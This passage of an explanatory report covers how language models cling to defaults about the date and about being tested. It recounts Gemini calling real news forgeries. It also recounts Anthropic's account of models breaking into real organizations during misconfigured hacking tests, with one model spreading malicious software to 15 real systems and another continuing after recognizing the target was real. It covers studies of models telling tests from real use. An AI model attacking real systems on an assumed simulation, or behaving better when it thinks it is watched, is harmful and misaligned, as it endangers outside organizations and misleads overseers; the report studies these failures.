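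This test is harsh because most of the stated years were decades from the real date, while a developer normally needs to shift a model's assumed date by only a year or two. Choosing the wrong verb tense may also do little harm. Whether a model uses the up-to-date facts it already has matters more in practice.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested this with a reform that merged 52 of Vietnam's 63 provinces into 23 new ones on July 1, 2025. Bình Dương, for example, is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. At least 20 of the 67 models tested knew about the reform. But when plain questions about old addresses gave no date, 14 of those 20 named only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised the figure to as much as 100%.

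(An old address may itself suggest that the user wants the old province. Phan and Nguyen included controls for what a question presupposes, but this could still explain some of the answers.)

These failures are silent, since an answer with only the old province gives the user no sign that it is out of date. The models had the defeater in their training data, but the question didn't prompt them to use it. The placement of the date also mattered. In a smaller follow-up on 80 addresses, 10 of 12 models with reasoning switched off still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers when the system prompt contained today's date. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These two setups differed in both reasoning and date placement, but Phan and Nguyen found that, for most models, a date in the question worked better than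 the same date in the system prompt. This is likely because a date in the question is part of the request, while the model can ignore a date in the system prompt as background.

Stating the date can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. Many open models automatically receive today's date in their system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six models questions from four standard benchmarks and changed only that date. Switching from one date to another within 2024–2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Most of the changes cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only about two percentage points.

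Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of answers, about the same as changing the number of prompts the computer processed at once (4.2%). This looks more like general sensitivity to small changes than reasoning about time. This sensitivity isn't a good reason to leave out the date, but researchers who want to repeat a test need to record it. None of the 11 evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default.

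A reminder of the date can become outdated. Published advice for Gemini 3 Flash includes a line that tells the model to follow the provided date when it searches for current information, and to remember that the year is 2025. A developer who copied that line and never updated it would have been giving the model the wrong year from January 1, 2026.

### Evidence dismissed as forgery

The researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 the day before its release on November 18, 2025. The model's initial training data ended in 2024. When he told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. He showed it news articles, images and search results. The model called them AI-generated fakes and listed details in the images as supposed proof.

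Karpathy then realized that he hadn't switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini found the news, accepted the date and apologized. This is one user's account of one conversation, but users of other Gemini versions have reported similar errors. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model noticed dates from 2025 and attributed them to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, it apologized, then described April 3, 2025 as about a year away. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding agent added made-up links to a user's website and explained that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user working links to current sources.

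In Reiter's default logic, a program accepts each new fact as true, so a defeater always works. A language model also has to judge whether a defeater is genuine, and some wariness is useful because users do try to mislead models. We can express the judgment with Bayes' rule:

odds of 2025 after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | 2025) / P(evidence | 2024)

Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that the year is 2025, or odds of 1 to 99. It puts the chance that a user would show it a 2025 news article at 50% if the year is 2025, and the chance that the user would forge one at 5% if it is still 2024. Seeing the article multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the chance that it is 2025 to only about 9%, so forgery remains the more likely explanation. More articles from the same user add little evidence, because someone who forged one would probably forge several.

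Search results that the user can't tamper with are much stronger evidence. If the chance of fake results is 0.01%, the search results multiply the odds that it is 2025 by 5,000, which raises the probability to 98%. This fits what happened when Karpathy switched on the search tool, although nobody has shown that Gemini calculates anything like these odds.

The weak point in this reasoning is the initial 1%. People use a model only after its training has ended, so a later year should have been likely from the start. If the initial chance had been 90%, the first article alone would have raised it to about 99%.

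Google Cloud's guide to Gemini 3 warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. It advises developers to tell the model that the information they provide is the only source of truth for the session. This advice is meant for fictional scenarios, though, and would also make a model accept forged articles. A search tool is the better remedy for mistakes about the date, because it lets the model check a claim instead of having to trust or distrust the user.

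### Real organizations in a simulated exercise

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine.

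According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation and had no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where they could look. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing. The developers had stated the false default in the prompt, whereas the defaults in this report's other cases came from training data or a general rule.

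Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this led to an intrusion.

| Model | Runs | Sign that the target was real | What its recorded reasoning says | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It couldn't reach the simulated company but found a real one with the same name on the internet | It eventually recognized that the system was real | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It had to register with outside services and use a public software registry | It considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was a simulation | No |
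| Internal research model | 1 | The system was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | It assumed a simulation, then concluded that the target was real | Yes, after gaining access |

Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model keeping its default assumption that it was in an exercise despite evidence against it. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing its harmful software would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this was "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. It didn't recognize the organizations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took this as a sign of a simulation. Because it also assumed that the year wasn't 2026, it treated that date on the machines as proof that someone had staged the environment.

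After that, the model never reconsidered. When outside systems began to install the software, the model assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems.

A good enough simulation would produce everything a real network does, so no single observation could have disproved the model's explanation. But as with the metal bowl in the microwave, even a small chance of a real target was reason enough to stop, because continuing against a real target would be much worse than stopping a test unnecessarily. Anthropic similarly says that the model's conduct fell short of ideal whatever it believed about its environment.

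Opus 4.7 at first assumed that it was in a simulation, but in all four runs it eventually recognized that the system it was attacking was real and continued the attack. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it kept its default assumption that the exercise permitted the attack. In its general analysis, Anthropic gives this explanation for all the runs in which a model continued after recognizing a real system, but in its description of the incident, it gives it for only two of the four.

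The internal research model was the only one of the three to abandon its default assumption. It did so only after breaking into the company's system, and Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. It was also the newest of the three, so newer models may handle such situations better. But each model faced a different exercise with different clues, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

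Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of the test environment. Anthropic says that the connection was already open and that the models did not deliberately try to escape. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Anthropic is judging its own products here, and it relies partly on recorded reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. When it published the account, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

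### How often models say they are being tested

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. They measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested without a prompt, or by asking it directly. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude:

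| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Counting only the unprompted mentions would make the newer model look less aware of tests. The second row shows that even Opus 4.6 failed to identify more than half of the tests when asked, so it apparently made the opposite error, taking many tests for real use.

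In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked questions such as whether a wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. They chose up to five questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another. AUROC, which here measures how well a model's answers separated tests from real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

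AUROC doesn't measure whether a model tends to call everything a test. Li and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, because a question that mentions evaluation may itself make a model suspicious. But that tendency matters for how a model acts. In one of their experiments, six models judged transcripts of real use and, on average, answered that the work was a test about half the time. The questions may have caused some of these errors, but the result suggests that models often mistake real use for a test when someone raises the possibility.

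The writing style of the model in the transcript also influenced the answers. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the model that produced the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Some apparent recognition of a test may therefore be a reaction to style.

Other evidence points to a real but imperfect ability to tell tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model in a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal states of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information was present in the models, but not that they used it to decide how to act.

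A wrong guess about whether it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. In many safety tests, a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in real use, and so look safer than it is. In a hacking exercise, a model that thinks it is being tested may behave worse because it expects no one to be harmed. Mistaking a test for real use is usually less harmful. The model may refuse a harmless exercise, leading developers to underestimate what it can do, but this doesn't put an outside company at risk.

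### Clearer limits and more realistic tests

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review found signs that models had reached the internet. It says checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously, work more closely with outside companies on security, and train its models further on conduct like that of Mythos 5. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also lists a temporary halt in training and organizational changes.

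These measures are sensible, but Anthropic's account includes no results showing how well they work. Checking connections and monitoring tests have the advantage of not depending on the model to guess correctly whether its surroundings are real.

Developers who worry that models behave better in tests can make the tests harder to tell from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations and have the model under test write a new final reply. Li and colleagues found that signs of the original model remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. The developer of a model called Beam instead compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates except in a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It adds that a model can recognize a test without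 mentioning it.

More realistic tests could worsen the problem in Anthropic's incidents. Cybersecurity exercises already include realistic details, so a convincing company website was weak evidence that the company was real. If developers remove the remaining differences between tests and real use, a model in a misconfigured test will have even less evidence to tell whether what it encounters is real.

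Anthropic suggests a simpler fix that avoids this conflict, telling the model exactly which systems it may attack. It thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had listed these systems. A model with such a list only has to check whether a company is on it, not work out whether the company is real. Opus 4.7 would also have had no reason to assume that a real company was part of the exercise. But the list would have to be correct, and the prompt in these tests was wrong even about the internet connection.
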